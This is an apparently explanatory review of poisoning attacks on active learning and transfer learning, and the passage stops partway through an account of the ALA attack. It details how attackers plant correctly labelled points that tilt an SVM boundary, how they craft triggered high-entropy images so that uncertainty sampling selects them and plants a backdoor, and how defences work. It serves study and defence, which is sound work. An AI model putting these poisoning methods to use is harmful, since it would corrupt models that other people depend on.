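# Poisoning attacks on active learning and transfer learning with small labelled datasets

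## How models are trained on few labels, and where poison can enter

Active learning and transfer learning are ways to train machine-learning models when labelled examples are scarce. Most models in this field are classifiers, which assign an image, a sound clip or a document to one of several classes. A classifier learns from examples that somebody has labelled with the correct class. Unlabelled examples are often easy to collect, but labelling them can take a lot of time or require an expert. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) cites an estimate that annotating one minute of speech takes ten minutes for words and nearly seven hours for phonemes. Marking genes and diseases in biomedical text usually requires a biologist with a doctorate.

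In active learning, training runs in rounds, and the model chooses which unlabelled examples a human annotator should label next. In transfer learning, the user builds a model for a new task from one already trained on another task, usually by someone else. The two methods are easy to combine, and a project that can afford only a few hundred labels has good reason to use both.

Each method also relies on material that the user did not make and can rarely check in full. Active learning draws on a large collection of data gathered from outside sources, and transfer learning starts from a model trained by someone else. An attacker who can plant examples in that data or tamper with that model can change what the finished model does. Research on such attacks, called poisoning, goes back at least to 2006, when researchers showed how to mislead a program that generated signatures of computer worms.

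### The active learning loop

Active learning usually starts from a small set of labelled examples, the seed labels, and a much larger set of unlabelled examples, the pool. The user trains a first model on the seeds. A rule called the acquisition function uses that model to score the examples in the pool, and an annotator labels the ones with the best scores. These examples move from the pool to the labelled set, and the user retrains the model. The loop repeats until the labelling budget, the number of labels the user can obtain, runs out or accuracy stops improving.

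Most current systems request labels in batches. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026), a comparison of methods for classifying documents, used batches of 100. *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models* (Gupte, Aklilu and colleagues, 2024) allowed as many labels per round as there were classes and ran 20 rounds, or 2,000 labels for a task with 100 classes. When the pool is too large to score in full, the acquisition function scores only a subsample.

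A toy example from Settles's survey shows how much accuracy can improve when the points to label are chosen carefully. The data were 400 points from two overlapping clouds, one per class. A simple classifier reached 70% accuracy when trained on 30 random points, and 90% when trained on 30 points chosen for being close to its current boundary between the classes. The gain was smaller on real text. After 30 labels, a classifier distinguishing messages about baseball from messages about hockey reached 81% with chosen messages and 73% with random ones.

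Even a small set of seeds can have a large effect on the model. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, Gupte and colleagues compared random seeds with seeds taken from the centres of clusters in the data. The central seeds gave a first model with 72.4% accuracy, 24.4 points higher than random seeds did. By the eighth round, the advantage had shrunk to between zero and three points for most acquisition functions. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* points out that a biased seed set may also distort the model's predicted probabilities, which many acquisition functions rely on.

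Active learning can also work on a stream, where examples arrive one at a time and the program must immediately decide whether to request a label for each one or discard it. A simple method is to request labels for examples that score above a set threshold. Settles found the pool version much more common in applied papers, but the stream version suits devices with little memory and deployed services that keep receiving new data.

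In pool-based active learning, a planted example must outrank others to get one of a fixed number of places in each round, but if it isn't selected, it usually stays in the pool and can be selected later. In stream-based active learning, it is considered once but only has to meet the threshold, and any number of planted examples can do so unless the operator sets a cap.

### How the pool is scored

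The most commonly used acquisition functions, and perhaps the simplest, belong to a family called uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples the current model is least sure about. For each example $x$, the model outputs probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ for the $K$ classes. We write $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ for the largest and second largest of these. Three formulas for this uncertainty are in common use.

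$$\text{least confidence: } 1 - p_{(1)}$$

$$\text{margin: } p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$$

$$\text{entropy: } -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

High values of least confidence and entropy mean the model is uncertain. A small margin also means uncertainty, so the acquisition function picks the examples with the smallest margin.

For example, a three-class model might output (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for one image and (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) for another. The first output has an entropy of 0.347 + 0.367 + 0.230, or about 0.94. The maximum for three classes is $\ln 3$, about 1.10. The table adds a third image to show that the formulas can give conflicting results.

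| Predicted probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.04 |

All three formulas rank the second image last. Least confidence scores the first and third images equally because it uses only the top class's probability. Margin ranks the first image highest because two of its classes have nearly equal probabilities. Entropy ranks the third highest because its remaining probability is spread more evenly. With only two classes, all three formulas select the example whose probability is nearest 0.5. Settles advises that margin and least confidence fit better when the aim is fewer wrong classifications, and entropy when the aim is accurate probabilities, but the experimental comparisons in that survey gave mixed results.

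These scores depend only on the model's output, not on where an example came from or whether it resembles anything else in the pool. Anyone who can see that output for their own example can therefore compute its score.

Other acquisition functions use more information. BALD runs the model several times with parts of it randomly switched off and picks the examples on which the runs disagree most. Diversity-based functions aim to cover the data. Coreset picks examples far from everything already labelled, while TypiClust groups the pool into clusters and picks typical members of each. *Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* (2026) describes the choice between uncertainty and coverage as a trade-off between exploiting the current model and exploring the data, which has led many researchers to combine the two approaches.

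Gupte and colleagues argue that uncertainty sampling remains effective at small labelling budgets when the model uses good pre-trained features, as it does when the user combines active learning with transfer learning. Several earlier studies had found it no better than random choice when labels were very few. Those findings suggested that it might go out of use at small budgets, which would have helped defenders.

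### Building on a pre-trained model

A classifier made by transfer learning has two parts. The feature extractor $f$ is the pre-trained part, and it turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers, $z = f(x)$, called features. The head $g$ is a small classifier that turns those features into a probability for each class. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability:

$$y = \arg\max_i \; g(f(x))_i$$

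The simplest head, known as a linear probe, is a single weight matrix $W$ with one row for each class, which gives the class scores $Wz$. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025) uses a linear probe and recommends it for limited labelled data because it has so few parameters to fit.

The user can leave the weights of $f$ unchanged, making it a frozen extractor, or continue training them on the new task, which is called fine-tuning. People with a few hundred labels usually freeze the extractor. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021) gives the standard reason, which is overfitting. It uses at most 500 examples per dataset, too few to determine the more than 25 million trainable weights in its image extractor, ResNet-50. If fine-tuned, the network would fit the accidents of those examples and do badly on new ones.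 ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 features, so a linear head for ten classes needs only about 20,000 weights.

Freezing the extractor also saves computation. According to *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification* (2025), training even a few weights inside the extractor requires running the data forward and backward through the whole network at every training step. With a frozen extractor, the user runs each example through once and stores the features. This matters more in active learning, where the user retrains the model and rescores the pool every round.

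Measurements with very few labels partly support the habit. *Freeze, Diffuse, Decode* (2025) compared the two approaches on predicting which small proteins kill each of six species of bacteria, with 20, 50 and 100 labelled examples. Fine-tuning was the best method on the full data but the weakest at 20 labels for every species, and it caught up only at around 100 labels. Its results at 20 labels varied so much between runs that several of the gaps were not statistically significant.

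But fine-tuning the extractor sometimes works better than freezing it. In a demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network trained on 30 images reached 63.6% accuracy from scratch, 69.5% with a frozen extractor and 76.7% with fine-tuning, which changed the extractor's weights in steps about 30 times smaller than the head's. The network was small and pre-trained on only 600 images, so this is weak evidence about a model with 25 million weights. In *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a test on satellite images of infrastructure, one large fine-tuned model lost only 9% of its score when the training data was cut to 30%, whereas linear probes scored low even with all the data. A frozen extractor also cannot adapt to inputs unlike those it was trained on, which *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes as a serious limitation for rare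 diseases and for outlining tumours in scans.

So freezing the extractor is common, and for good reasons, but not universal. Whether it is frozen matters for security because a frozen copy of a public model computes the same features on the attacker's computer as on the victim's.

### What an attacker may want, and may know

Poisoning happens during training, unlike attacks that only alter the inputs of a finished model. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, from model poisoning, where the attacker changes the model's weights directly. A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has made or altered to change the trained model.

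Attackers may have one of three aims. The crudest is to lower overall accuracy until the model is useless, which NIST calls an availability attack. The victim will probably notice this because measured accuracy drops. The second is to cause one chosen error, such as making the model label a particular photograph of a cat as a dog, while leaving its answers for all other inputs unchanged. The third is to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a set pattern, called the trigger. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. A backdoor is harder to carry out because the attacker must influence the training and later also place the trigger in an input. However, the attacker can reuse it, and a victim who tests only on clean inputs may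 see nothing wrong.

Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), write the second aim as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{X_p} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t; \theta'),\, y_{\text{adv}}\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta' = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(X_p \cup X_c; \theta),\, Y\big)$$

The right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training, which finds the weights $\theta'$ that minimise the loss $\mathcal{L}$, a measure of error, on the clean examples $X_c$ and the poisoned examples $X_p$ together, given their labels $Y$. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses $X_p$, within limits such as looking natural, so that the resulting model $F$ gives the target input $x_t$ the wrong class $y_{\text{adv}}$. For a backdoor, the attacker targets many inputs carrying the trigger rather than a single input. To ruin accuracy, the attacker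 instead maximises the average error on test data.

This formula does not account for selection in active learning, where all of $X_p$ sits in the pool but only the examples that the acquisition function selects reach the training set. Müller and Böttinger conclude that an active learner is in this sense harder to poison than an ordinary one, because the same example has to be selected and then do damage. Success at getting selected is measured by the poison selection rate, the share of poisoned examples in the pool that active learning sends for labelling.

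The attacker in this setting usually does not write the labels. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example carries the label an honest annotator would give it. For example, a doctored picture of a dog still looks like a dog, so the annotator labels it "dog". According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than attacks with false labels, but they rest on a more realistic assumption about what an attacker controls. They are the natural case for active learning, because the victim pays somebody to supply correct labels.

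The attacker's knowledge also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights. In a grey-box attack, the attacker can submit inputs and see only the model's confidence scores, which are the probabilities in the table above. These scores are enough to compute least confidence, margin or entropy for a candidate example before planting it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can submit inputs but sees only the predicted label.

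Usage varies, and NIST's grey-box category is looser. It covers any attacker whose knowledge is between full and minimal, including one who knows a network's design but not its weights. The narrower definitions also fit transfer learning poorly, because an attacker who has downloaded the same public extractor as the victim knows nearly all of the model's weights but may know nothing about the head.

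### The entry points

Poison can enter such a system in four places: the unlabelled pool, the labelled set, the pre-trained weights, and the data used to train those weights.

The pool is the most exposed, because it is meant to take in outside data. Goldblum and colleagues describe two routes, neither of which requires a break-in. An outsider can put altered files on the web and wait for an automatic collector to pick them up, or can send them directly to a service that learns from what it receives, such as a spam filter. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that, for models already in service, tampering with the original training set usually takes an insider, while an outsider can reach the new data that arrives after deployment. As described above, however, a planted example does nothing until the acquisition function selects it.

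The labelled set has no such filter, so everything in it goes straight into training. The people who could alter it are the user's own staff, the annotators or the firm that employs them, and an intruder with write access to the files. If the seed labels came from a public dataset, its maintainers and contributors could also have altered them. An attacker with this access can also falsify labels, which is much simpler than any clean-label attack.

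Whoever trained and published the pre-trained weights, or anyone who gained control of the site where users download them, could have altered them. The user may then start from a model that contains a backdoor before obtaining any labels. NIST treats this as a supply-chain problem and calls designing models that withstand such tampering a critical open problem.

The data used to train the weights is the furthest of the four from the user, and if it comes from the web, almost anyone who can publish there can add to it. The model's publisher may be honest and still pass the poison on. A user who downloads only the weights has no training data to inspect, and cleaning their own 500 examples does not help if the fault is in the extractor.

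An attacker can also exploit a pre-trained model without modifying it. Most transfer learning starts from a few standard public models, as Goldblum and colleagues note, so an attacker can download the likely candidates and use them to design poison that enters through the pool. Attackers rely on these models to create feature collisions, which are pairs of inputs that look different to people but have nearly the same features.

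### Why a small budget changes the arithmetic

Twenty-five poisoned examples make up 0.05% of a training set with 50,000 labels, but 5% of one with 500. Their share of a single class can be far higher. If the 500 labels are split equally among ten classes, each class has 50, and 25 clean-label poisoned examples placed in one class would make up half of it.

This comparison takes for granted that all 25 get in. Suppose an attacker plants $P$ examples in a pool of $N$, the user buys $B$ labels, and the poison selection rate is $r$. The poisoned share of the newly labelled examples is then

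$$\frac{rP}{B}$$

If the user chose at random, $r$ would be about $B/N$, and the share would be about $P/N$ whatever the budget. With 25 poisoned examples in a pool of 50,000 and a budget of 500 labels, the expected number of poisoned examples selected is 0.25, so most such projects would select none. If the acquisition function instead picks every poisoned example, $r$ is 1 and the share is 5%, a hundred times as much. A small budget therefore helps the attacker mainly when they can steer the selection. Whether 5% is enough to do harm depends on the attack and the model.

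Several kinds of study provide evidence on that question. Controlled experiments can show that an attack works under stated assumptions and, by changing one thing at a time, why it works. Most of them use stored labels in place of an annotator, so they cannot show whether a person would have noticed something odd. A test with paid annotators can show this for the images and the service it used. Tests of defences show how well a defence stops the attacks its designers tried, which may be weaker than those of an attacker who has studied the defence. Proofs cover every attack that fits their assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of, but the assumptions are often far from a real neural network. Only observation of deployed systems can show whether anyone carries out these attacks outside the laboratory, and it misses the attacks that nobody detected.

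## Experiments on linear classifiers: steering which examples get labelled

The first experiments on this threat used simple classifiers, and the attacker's aim was to make the labelling budget less effective, not to plant a backdoor. In *Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment*, Zhao, Long and colleagues (2012) considered intrusion detection and spam filtering, where some of the people supplying the pool are the ones the classifier should catch. They modelled the contest between attacker and learner as a game and proposed two attacks. The adding attack puts extra examples into the pool, and the deleting attack removes examples so that the annotator never sees them. Adding is much easier for an outsider than deleting. Both attacks made the choice of examples less efficient in tests on an active learner built on naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each feature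 of an input, such as each word in an email, as separate evidence for a class.

Security teams can't easily give up active learning in response to these attacks. Brad Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014) argued in *Adversarial Active Learning* that they need it more than most, because spammers and malware writers keep changing what they send and defenders need new labels to keep up. *Scalable Platform for Malicious Content Detection Integrating Machine Learning and Manual Review*, a thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, used a malware collection of over a million samples spanning two and a half years. Sending a small fraction of them to human reviewers appreciably improved detection.

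Brad Miller and colleagues called their work an open problem paper. It discusses weaknesses that active learning introduces or makes worse, and presents a software testbed, SALT, for studying them. It also includes an attack on a linear classifier, which David Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, later described and criticised. (David Miller works at Pennsylvania State University and is not the Brad Miller of the 2014 paper, who was at Berkeley.)

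By their account, the 2014 attacker adds one example to the pool in each round. The attacker chooses an example close to the classifier's current boundary, where uncertainty sampling will pick it, and whose label will reduce accuracy as much as possible. This attacker knows the acquisition function, the exact classifier after every round and the true distribution of the data. The annotator may also give the planted examples wrong labels, although David Miller and colleagues say the 2014 paper is not very clear about this.

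### How a truthful label can tilt the boundary

Wrong labels near the boundary obviously do harm. It is less obvious that correct ones can, but three points are enough to show it.

Both Miller papers used a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that computes $w \cdot x + b$ for an input $x$ and predicts the positive class if the result is above zero. If a straight line can separate the two classes, the basic version chooses the line with the widest empty gap on either side, which is why it is also known as a maximum-margin classifier. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) gives the problem it solves:

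$$\min_{w,\,b} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 \text{ for every labelled point } i$$

Here $y_i$ is the class of point $i$, either $+1$ or $-1$. The gap is $2/\lVert w \rVert$ wide, so a smaller $\lVert w \rVert$ makes it wider.

Suppose the true boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = 0$, and the learner has two labelled points, a positive one at $(2, 0)$ and a negative one at $(-2, 0)$. The solution is $w = (0.5, 0)$ and $b = 0$, so the learned boundary matches the true one. The gap between the two classes is 4 units wide.

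The attacker now adds the point $(0.01, 5)$ to the pool. It is only 0.01 from the boundary, so uncertainty sampling picks it ahead of anything further away. It lies just to the right of the true boundary, so the annotator truthfully labels it positive. In the new solution all three points sit on the edges of the gap, and the three constraints become equations:

$$2w_1 + b = 1, \qquad -2w_1 + b = -1, \qquad 0.01\,w_1 + 5w_2 + b = 1$$

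The first two give $w_1 = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, as before. Putting these into the third gives $5w_2 = 0.995$, so $w_2 = 0.199$. The angle $\theta$ by which the boundary has tilted follows from the ratio of the two weights:

$$\tan\theta = \frac{w_2}{w_1} = \frac{0.199}{0.5} = 0.398, \qquad \theta \approx 21.7^\circ$$

The new boundary is the line $x_1 = -0.398\,x_2$. The classifier now labels the point $(-1, 4)$ positive, although it lies one unit inside the negative side.

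The old boundary already classified the planted point correctly. It moved because a maximum-margin classifier also maximises the gap between the classes, and the planted point left almost no gap on one side of the old boundary. As *A Comparison of the Triangle Algorithm and SMO* (2016) explains, if each class includes all the space between its own points, the best boundary crosses the shortest line between the two classes at its midpoint and at a right angle. The positive class was a single point but is now the whole segment from $(2, 0)$ to $(0.01, 5)$, and the new boundary runs parallel to that segment.

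The planted point can be lower. At a height $h$ of 2 or more, the tilt $\theta$ satisfies $\tan\theta = 1.99/h$, so it is about 11 degrees at a height of 10 and 45 degrees at a height of 2. A point at the same height as some of the ordinary data can therefore do more damage than a remote one, and it looks less odd.

Without $x_2$, the data has only one dimension, so the attacker can shift the boundary but not tilt it. If the labelled points are 2 and −2 and the attacker plants 0.01, its truthful label moves the learned boundary from 0 to −0.995, halfway between −2 and 0.01, and the classifier is worse for that round. The harm is temporary, because the label also shrinks the range that could contain the true boundary from 4 units to 2.01. If the attacker plants another point at the new boundary, its truthful label will cut the range to about 1. An attacker who keeps doing this helps the learner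 find the true boundary by binary search.

That search is the standard example of why active learning saves labels. In *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions*, Ben-Eliezer, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) report that a learner that chooses which points to label needs about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels, rather than $1/\varepsilon$, to learn a one-dimensional boundary to within an error of $\varepsilon$. For an error of 1%, that is roughly 7 labels instead of 100. They also note that for most more complicated classifiers, the advantage disappears in the worst case.

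In two dimensions, the learner has to find the boundary's angle as well as its position. Among lines through the origin, the label on $(0.01, 5)$ rules out almost every tilt in one direction and none in the other, so the learned boundary can fall anywhere in the remaining range. Each further dimension adds another angle that the learner can get wrong.

### The objections to the 2014 attack

David Miller and colleagues first objected to the assumption that the annotator gives wrong labels, because they thought an annotator was unlikely to make such mistakes often. A later review, *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019), softens this objection and calls the assumption reasonable if the annotator is unreliable or is an insider working against the project.

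Their second objection was that even an insider could not realistically know the true distribution of the data, since anyone who did could write down the best possible classifier without any training. The attacker's knowledge of the exact boundary after every round is also a strong assumption. An outsider would have to work it out by submitting many inputs between rounds, and the number needed grows with the number of features. The 2014 example had two features, while a document or an image can have tens of thousands.

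They also pointed out that the 2014 attack targeted a system with no defences. A real annotator might refuse to label a strange example, and an anomaly check might detect so many points clustered near the boundary.

Their own attacker is weaker, but by less than these objections might suggest. It doesn't know the true distribution, and the annotator labels everything honestly by a fixed rule, which makes this a clean-label attack. But the attacker knows the labelled set, the pool and the current boundary in every round, so it is a white-box attacker, and the objection about the boundary applies to it too.

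### An attack with correct labels

In each round, this attacker takes every example in the pool and the labelled set and moves it straight onto the current boundary. In mathematical terms this is a projection:

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

For example, if the boundary is $x_1 = 0$, the point $(1.3, 2)$ becomes $(0, 2)$. The classifier is maximally uncertain about every projected point, so uncertainty sampling will choose whichever one the attacker plants. Because the points come from real data, they are spread along the boundary much as real data is.

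The attacker then plants the candidate whose label would teach the classifier least. The measure for this is expected utility, which some learners use as an acquisition function:

$$U(x) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{j \in L} p_{\theta^+}(y_j \mid x_j) + \sum_{j \in R}\sum_{y'} p_\theta(y' \mid x_j)\, p_{\theta^+}(y' \mid x_j)\Big)$$

The formula averages over the labels $y$ that the annotator might give $x$, weighting each by its probability under the current classifier $\theta$. Retraining with that label would give a new classifier $\theta^+$, which is scored by an average over all $N$ examples. For the labelled examples, $L$, which now include $x$, the score is the probability that $\theta^+$ gives to the known label. For the rest of the pool, $R$, it is how far $\theta^+$ agrees with $\theta$. A learner using this measure picks the example with the highest score,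 and the attacker plants the one with the lowest. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025), a theoretical treatment of linear classifiers, describes the same danger of a learner using up its labels on manipulated examples that teach it little.

The first test used the same artificial data as the 2014 paper, two clouds of 105 points each, centred on $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Ten of these 210 points, five per class, were the labelled seed set, and another ten labelled points helped convert the SVM's output into probabilities. The remaining 190 made up the pool, and the error was measured on 400 separate points. The annotator was a program that labelled points without mistakes, using the true boundary, $x_1 = 0$.

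In a single run with pure uncertainty sampling, nine rounds of attack visibly tilted the boundary, so the attack does not depend on wrong labels. Averaged over ten runs, the planted examples raised the test error for about the first 15 labels. The harm then faded, and the classifier ended up with a good boundary.

Uncertainty sampling chose the planted example every time, so the poison selection rate and the poisoned share of the new labels were both 100%. Apart from its seeds, the classifier learned only from examples the attacker had made, yet it still recovered. David Miller and colleagues explain that once the boundary is nearly right, truthful labels on points along it may even help refine it. They expect that wrong labels could make the damage permanent.

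Tilting the boundary can also do only limited harm with these two clouds. By the standard formula for the normal distribution, 2.3% of points fall on the wrong side of the true boundary for their cloud. Tilting the boundary about the origin raises this to 3.2% at 22 degrees and 7.9% at 45 degrees.

The second test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a linear SVM that had to tell 5s from 6s. Each image has 784 pixels, so the classifier had 784 features instead of two. There were as many seeds and pool examples as before, and the test set had 918 images. The attack delayed learning much more than it did on the two clouds. The extra dimensions are a likely reason, since they give the boundary many more ways to be wrong, but the data and the annotator also differed between the two tests, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of dimension.

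The labels in the digit test are also harder to call truthful. Some of the planted images were a 5 and a 6 laid over each other, and the annotator was a second SVM that was trained on the entire data set and always gave an answer. A person might well have called such an image neither digit and thrown it out, as David Miller and colleagues had themselves suggested when they criticised the 2014 attack.

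With only ten runs, small differences between methods mean little. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (2024) ran margin sampling 100 times on one dataset, then averaged smaller groups of those runs to test how reliable the averages were. Some averages were worse than random selection and others much better, and they were not all close to the true mean until the groups reached 50 runs. The number needed will vary with the data. In the two-cloud test, all ten runs also drew on the same 210 points, so they show how much results depend on the choice of seeds but not how much they would change with fresh data. With 400 test points and an error of around 3%, chance alone can easily shift the measured error by a percentage point.

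So experiments of this size can establish that truthful labels are enough for an attack, and they can show a large effect such as the long delay on the digits, but they can't measure how much accuracy a real project would lose to an attack. The attacker also had generous access, adding one planted example for every label the learner requested. After 20 rounds, there were 20 planted examples alongside an original pool of 190. An attacker targeting a pool of 50,000 images would not need many more examples, but would need to know the boundary just as precisely and insert each new example before the next selection.

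### Mixing the selection rules

David Miller and colleagues proposed defending the learner by making its selections unpredictable. In each round, the learner uses either expected utility or random selection with probability $p$, and uncertainty sampling otherwise. Their reported results for mixtures use expected utility, so $p = 0$ means pure uncertainty sampling and $p = 1$ means pure expected utility.

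This works because the learner chooses planted examples on the boundary mainly in rounds that use uncertainty sampling. At $p = 0.75$, those are only about 5 of every 20 rounds. If expected utility never picks a planted example, the poisoned share of new labels falls from 100% to about 25%. Random selection would pick roughly one planted example in the first 20 rounds, because nearly all of the pool is still clean then.

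The results on the digits were as follows.

| Selection rule | With the attack | Without the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling only ($p = 0$) | Worst of all | Best of all |
| Mixed ($p$ from 0.25 to 0.75) | Better as $p$ rises, with a fast and steady fall in error at 0.75 | Little difference between values of $p$ |
| Expected utility only ($p = 1$) | Fastest improvement at first, but a poorer final boundary | Also a poorer final boundary |
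| Random only | Good | Poor |

The mixtures behaved the same way on the two clouds. They did better under attack as $p$ rose from 0.25 to 0.75, and differed little without an attack. The order was the same on two quite different datasets, which makes it more believable than ten runs on either one would. Random selection again resisted the attack, but its final boundary was less accurate than the mixtures'.

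One reason to keep uncertainty sampling, even though the attacker exploits it, is that expected utility on its own tended to pick many examples from the same class, so it ended up with a poorer boundary. Another is that uncertainty sampling is good at finding unknown classes in the pool, which in security work may be new kinds of attack. David Miller, Xiang and Kesidis add that security analysts often have several aims, such as finding outliers or confirming the most urgent cases, and a mixture can serve more than one of them.

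The defence has a drawback on the digits. Pure uncertainty sampling was the best method there when nobody attacked, so a project that mixes gives up some of that advantage in every round, whether or not it is ever attacked. David Miller and colleagues say that mixing involves no significant loss of accuracy or speed, which seems right for the two clouds. A user with a budget of a few hundred labels might reasonably hesitate over the loss on the digits, though it looks small compared with the delay that the attack caused.

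A bigger gap in the evidence is that the attacker in these tests always planted examples aimed at uncertainty sampling, however the learner chose what to label. An attacker who knew about the mixture could also plant examples that score well on expected utility, which David Miller and colleagues did not test. In a later review, they acknowledge that attackers who know about a defence have often beaten it by targeting it directly. The tests also covered only attacks meant to reduce accuracy. In 2025, Zhi and colleagues used the selection step to get a backdoor into the training set of a deep network, and a backdoor may need far fewer of the labels.

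## Experiments on deep networks: planting a backdoor through the selection step

A poisoned example must meet two conditions to plant a backdoor in an active learner. The acquisition function must select it, and once it is labelled, training on it must lead the model to associate the trigger with the attacker's class. These conditions can conflict. Uncertainty sampling will usually skip an image that the model classifies confidently, even if training on it would be an effective way to create the backdoor, while an image that is always selected may not help create the backdoor at all.

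Adding the trigger also changes the model's output, so it can lower the ranking of an image that was likely to be selected. If the attack starts to work, the model should become more confident about triggered images of the attacker's class, and uncertainty sampling would then be less likely to pick those still in the pool.

### Which images teach a trigger best

In most of the experiments in *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (Mendez, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, the attacker alters images that the learner has already chosen. These experiments therefore test whether poisoned images teach the model the backdoor, but not whether the learner would select them. The data were MNIST digits, photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes (GTSRB) and small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). The models were a small convolutional network and two deeper ones, ResNet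 and Inception. Each learner started with about 2% of the data and used uncertainty sampling to select batches of 500 to 1,500 images for up to 15 rounds.

In the main experiment, the attacker put a small pattern, such as a white square, on 1% or 5% of the images in each batch and changed their labels to the target class. The attacker chose either the images the model was most confident about, the ones it was least confident about, or random ones. The table gives the final attack success rates when 5% of each 1,500-image batch was poisoned.

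| Network and data | Most confident | Random | Least confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 99.4% | 99.5% | 97.7% |
| Small network, GTSRB | 95.1% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 72.8% | 33.1% |
| ResNet, MNIST | 97.5% | 91.4% | 19.4% |
| ResNet, GTSRB | 94.6% | 79.1% | 45.5% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 80.5% | 18.7% | 7.2% |
| Inception, MNIST | 90.4% | 69.5% | 84.2% |
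| Inception, GTSRB | 54.6% | 65.4% | 72.1% |
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 64.7% | 53.8% |

For the small network on MNIST and GTSRB, the choice of images hardly mattered. On CIFAR-10 it mattered a lot for all three networks, and the images the model was least sure about, which uncertainty sampling selects first, worked worst for planting the backdoor. Mendez suggests that the model learns more reliably from images it is confident about, and that uncertain images are ambiguous or noisy.

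The ResNet results are weaker evidence than they look. When the attacker used the most confident images, ResNet's accuracy on clean images fell by 32 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 66 on GTSRB. A model that puts most images in the target class gets a high attack success rate even if it hasn't learned the trigger. The CIFAR-10 results for the other two networks are better evidence, because clean accuracy fell by only about 9 points for the small network and 1 point for Inception.

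These labels were also false, and that may decide which images teach best. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the push that an example gives to the score $s_y$ of its labelled class depends on the probability $p_y$ the model already gives that class:

$$\left|\frac{\partial(-\ln p_y)}{\partial s_y}\right| = 1 - p_y$$

A correctly labelled image with $p_y = 0.95$ gives a push of only 0.05, so the model learns almost nothing from it or its trigger. If $p_y$ is 0.3, the push is 0.7. A false label usually has a low $p_y$, so even an image the model classifies confidently gives a large push. So in a clean-label attack, the model could well learn the trigger better from uncertain images, and the conflict in the table might shrink or even reverse.

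Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) give some support for this in *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*. They describe an earlier clean-label attack that puts the trigger on the images that are hardest to classify, so that the network has to rely on the trigger, and they say it works less well with false labels. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues likewise argue that images contribute unequally to clean-label backdoors, so an attacker who picks them at random needs more of them.

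But the highest-ranked images don't always make the best set to poison. In one test by Li, Sun and colleagues, the 500 CIFAR-10 images whose features the trigger changed least worked worse than 500 random images, apparently because the top 500 were too alike. A random 500 from the top 5,000 worked better than either set.

Mendez also tested poisoned images that kept their correct labels, using a trigger that slightly warps the image. With up to 5% of each batch poisoned, the small network reached 95% attack success on MNIST and 92% on CIFAR-10, but only 44% on GTSRB. The attacker could poison only images of the target class. GTSRB has 43 classes, so a batch of 1,500 images contains on average about 35 from the target class, fewer than the 75 the attacker was allowed to poison. This test didn't compare confident with uncertain images, so it doesn't show which are more effective for planting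 the backdoor when labels are correct.

### Making poison that uncertainty sampling will select

Zhi and colleagues designed their attack, ALA, to meet both conditions while keeping the labels correct. ALA targets a deployed, well-trained model whose owner uses active learning to adapt it to new data that differs from the original training set. The attacker has the model's current weights and can alter some of the new images before they enter the pool, but cannot change labels or access the original training data.

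The attack starts from images that the model already classifies with low confidence. ALA ranks the pool by entropy, and the attacker labels images by hand from the top of the list until enough of them belong to the target class. To find 50 images of one class out of ten, the attacker would have to label about 500 if the classes were evenly mixed. Ranking the whole pool also requires more access than an outsider who can only add images would have.

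ALA then searches for a high-entropy version of each chosen image. It makes many slightly altered copies, for example with added noise, blur or a change in brightness, puts the trigger on each, and keeps the copy with the highest entropy. The next round starts from that copy with its trigger removed. Because ALA measures entropy with the trigger in place, it can make up for any certainty the trigger adds.

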